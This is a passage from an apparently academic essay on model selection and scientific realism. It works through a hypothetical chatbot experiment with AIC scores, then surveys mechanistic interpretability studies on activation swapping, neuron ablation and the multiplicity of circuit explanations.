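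Myrvold and Harper think "interpolative" is slightly misleading, because the guarantee doesn't cover gaps between the old data points either. They fit the orbital periods of the six planets known to Newton with a quartic, a polynomial with five adjustable coefficients. If all future measurements came from those six planets, the quartic would predict better than Kepler's law, because it comes closer to the actual values. It would be less reliable at distances between the planets. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020) criticise AIC and its variants on similar grounds in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, and propose other estimators for such points. Such estimators still need some assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

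In the chatbot experiment, the user-knowledge and jargon hypotheses have equal scores on the six original messages. For 50 new replies, spread evenly over those messages, AIC estimates a log-likelihood of −24.5 for both. Suppose the experimenter then freezes the fitted rates and sends the message from a novice who uses jargon.

| 50 replies to a novice who uses jargon | User-knowledge | Reacts to jargon |
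|---|---|---|
| Expected number with a definition | 43 | 13 |
| Log-likelihood if 42 contain one | −22.1 | −59.0 |
| Log-likelihood if 13 contain one | −76.4 | −28.7 |

Whatever the replies turn out to be, one hypothesis does about as well as AIC estimated and the other fails badly. The old scores did not indicate which one would fail. The cue list makes no prediction, because it has no rate for a seventh cue. This is true even in outcome C, where its AIC is nearly 28 points better than that of user-knowledge.

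A modest change in how people write is enough to separate two hypotheses that tied on AIC. Suppose the chatbot responds to what users know, and 30 of the next 300 messages it receives come from novices who have picked up some jargon. The jargon hypothesis would then fall about 24 units of log-likelihood behind the knowledge hypothesis.

Further training can invalidate the guarantee for every candidate at once. If developers train the chatbot to explain itself more often, its rate of definitions for experts might rise from 0.26 to 0.60 while the rate for novices stays the same. On 300 new replies, the hypotheses fitted before the update would score about −198 on average, instead of the −147 that AIC estimated. The update lowers the score by about 51 units, whereas AIC's correction for overfitting was only 2. The experimenter can estimate the two rates again, and the division into novices and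 experts may well still hold, but she would need replies from the updated system to find out. The same applies when a company replaces one version of a system with another under the same name.

### The realist's reply

If a hypothesis keeps predicting correctly as the tests change, a realist will say that it has probably captured something real. Myrvold and Harper defend a specific version of this reply against Sober's instrumentalism. They argue that a good theory not only predicts but also lets us use different phenomena to measure the same causal quantity, and that those measurements agree.

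Their example is Newton's argument that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. If that law holds, each planet's orbit gives an estimate of the acceleration towards the Sun at any distance. At seven times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where none of the six planets travels, the estimates range from 0.8055 to 0.8120 Earth–Sun distances per year squared. The orbits also keep almost the same orientation from one circuit to the next, which is an independent measurement of the same law. The coefficients of the quartic have no causal meaning, so there is no reason to trust them where there are no data.

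Halley's comet, whose distance from the Sun varies far more than any planet's, returned in 1759 as Alexis Clairaut had predicted from Newton's theory. Myrvold and Harper maintain that even before then astronomers had good reason to dismiss curves that matched Newton's law only at the planets' distances, but AIC could not have supplied that reason.

The experimenter could also check whether different measurements agree. In outcome C, 70% of replies to the misspelled message contained a definition. Suppose the chatbot gives definitions in 98% of replies when it takes the user for a novice and 8% when it takes the user for an expert. It must then take the person who misspells the term for a novice about 69% of the time. Suppose she also finds that it recommends an introductory article to 60% of the users it takes for novices and 10% of those it takes for experts. If one estimate of the user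 drives both behaviours, it should recommend an article in about 44% of replies to the misspelled message. By the same reasoning, it should recommend one in about 29% of replies to users who cite a paper.

Separate cue lists for the two behaviours would need twelve rates. With a shared estimate, the six rates for recommendations follow from the six for definitions plus two more numbers, so only eight numbers have to be fitted. If the two behaviours agree, the shared-estimate hypothesis will usually get the better score, and it will have passed a test it could easily have failed.

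This is a good reason to believe some common state causes both behaviours. It is a weaker reason to call that state an estimate of what the user knows, because a count of technical words could also cause both, just as Andrews's non-mental concept of detection could link the chimpanzees' choices. The realist needs further tests to show what the state represents.

*State of the field*, a survey by Douglas and Magnus, reports that philosophers also disagree about how much a successful prediction of something new should count. The likelihood is the same whether the investigator proposed the hypothesis before or after seeing the result, so the order matters only if the investigator could have adjusted the hypothesis to fit it.

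### Evidence from inside as further data

An experimenter can also examine what happens inside an AI system between the message and the reply. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that researchers differ over what to treat as the mechanism. Some study individual neurons, while others study features spread over many neurons, or the circuits that connect neurons or features. For model selection, the activations and the results of interfering with them are further data, and a hypothesis can be scored on them once it assigns them probabilities.

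Such data can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same replies. When the chatbot can misjudge its users, the user-knowledge hypothesis allows exactly the same six rates as the cue list. Suppose the experimenter finds a place in the network that seems to hold the estimate of the user's knowledge. She runs the message with related jargon, but replaces the activations there with those from a message asking for plain words. If every cue works through a single estimate there, the rate of definitions should rise from 0.24 to 0.90, the rate for plain words in outcome A. If the jargon cue has a separate link to the response, the rate should stay near 0.24.

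Suppose 43 of 50 replies now contain a definition. The log-likelihood of this result is −20.6 under the shared-estimate hypothesis and −63.3 under the separate-links hypothesis, so the two are no longer tied and the shared-estimate hypothesis leads by nearly 43 units.

But she has to account for how she found the place. If she picked the best of 10,000 candidate places, spreading the prior evenly over them reduces the lead by up to 9 units, and a large lead remains. If she searched all possible sets of 12 neurons among 10,000, the reduction could reach 90 units, more than the experiment added. In that case, she should repeat the swap on fresh messages with the set already fixed. She should also check whether the place only holds the decision to give a definition, since copying that decision would change the reply under either hypothesis. If the swap also changes how often the chatbot recommends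 an introductory article, a shared estimate becomes more plausible.

An intervention is informative only if the rival hypotheses predict different results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to rephrased and new questions. This could be taken to mean that the selected neurons held the information about the capital.

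But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons' activations were almost the same for every question. Apparently the network depended on a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that the signal carried anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. Setting the neurons to zero would damage the answers whether they carried a constant signal or information about particular capitals, so the evidence for the constant signal comes from the swap.

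### How many internal explanations pass the same tests?

Even data from inside the system would leave a tie if many explanations passed every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a given standard.

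Méloux and colleagues first studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. They wanted to know which method the network used and where it carried out each step.

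Researchers usually start in one of two ways. They may look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They may instead start with an algorithm and look for a way to map it onto the network, as Sutter and colleagues did. With only two candidate algorithms, 159 mappings correctly predicted the effect of every swap of activations, including some for each algorithm.

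As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The counts for the larger networks are underestimates, because the search left out the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A bigger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

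However, these results come from very easy tests. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so few inputs can expose a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They had expected this because a network that computes more functions should have less spare capacity. They acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

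Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparser explanations did not single one out, and they ask why one extra neuron should rule out an entirely different explanation. AIC and BIC would not help either. They penalise the number of free parameters, k, and the network's weights are not free parameters, so a circuit with an extra neuron need not have a higher k. If all the surviving explanations fit perfectly and have no free parameters, their scores are equal.

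Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict and control a system may not need a unique explanation. People who do need one could adopt stricter standards, such as a fuller version of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but criticises it for giving only a yes-or-no result, which ignores differences in quality. A likelihood for the results of interventions would at least give a graded score.

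Later studies found similar multiplicity in language models but differ on how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that it persists in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that the structurally different circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the search had in effect found several versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. If that is typical, two careful analysts could report mechanisms that really differ.

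Yavuz used two-step questions to test how many neurons in a group are needed. To name the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, for example, a system has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the activations they had when the question asked only for the first step. This made the first-step answer, such as "France", more probable than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases across three language models. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

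Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This happened mostly when the language model had been less confident in the correct answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less confident" after seeing some of the results. So a statement like "these 12 neurons produce the answer" can correctly describe the group's effect while wrongly implying that every neuron in it is necessary.

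Several sufficient sets are less of a problem for the user-knowledge hypothesis than several interpretations of the same set, because the chatbot could store its estimate of the user's knowledge in more than one place. But if the same activations can equally be read as "the user is a novice" or "the message contains little jargon", the experimenter doesn't yet know which they represent. To find out, she would have to swap in activations from messages where the two differ, such as the novice's message full of jargon.

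She would also have to try other technical terms. In Yavuz's experiments, the effects of a group of neurons carried over to rephrasings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions, as one would expect of neurons involved with particular facts. A state that tracks what users know in general should have the same effect on terms she did not use to find it.
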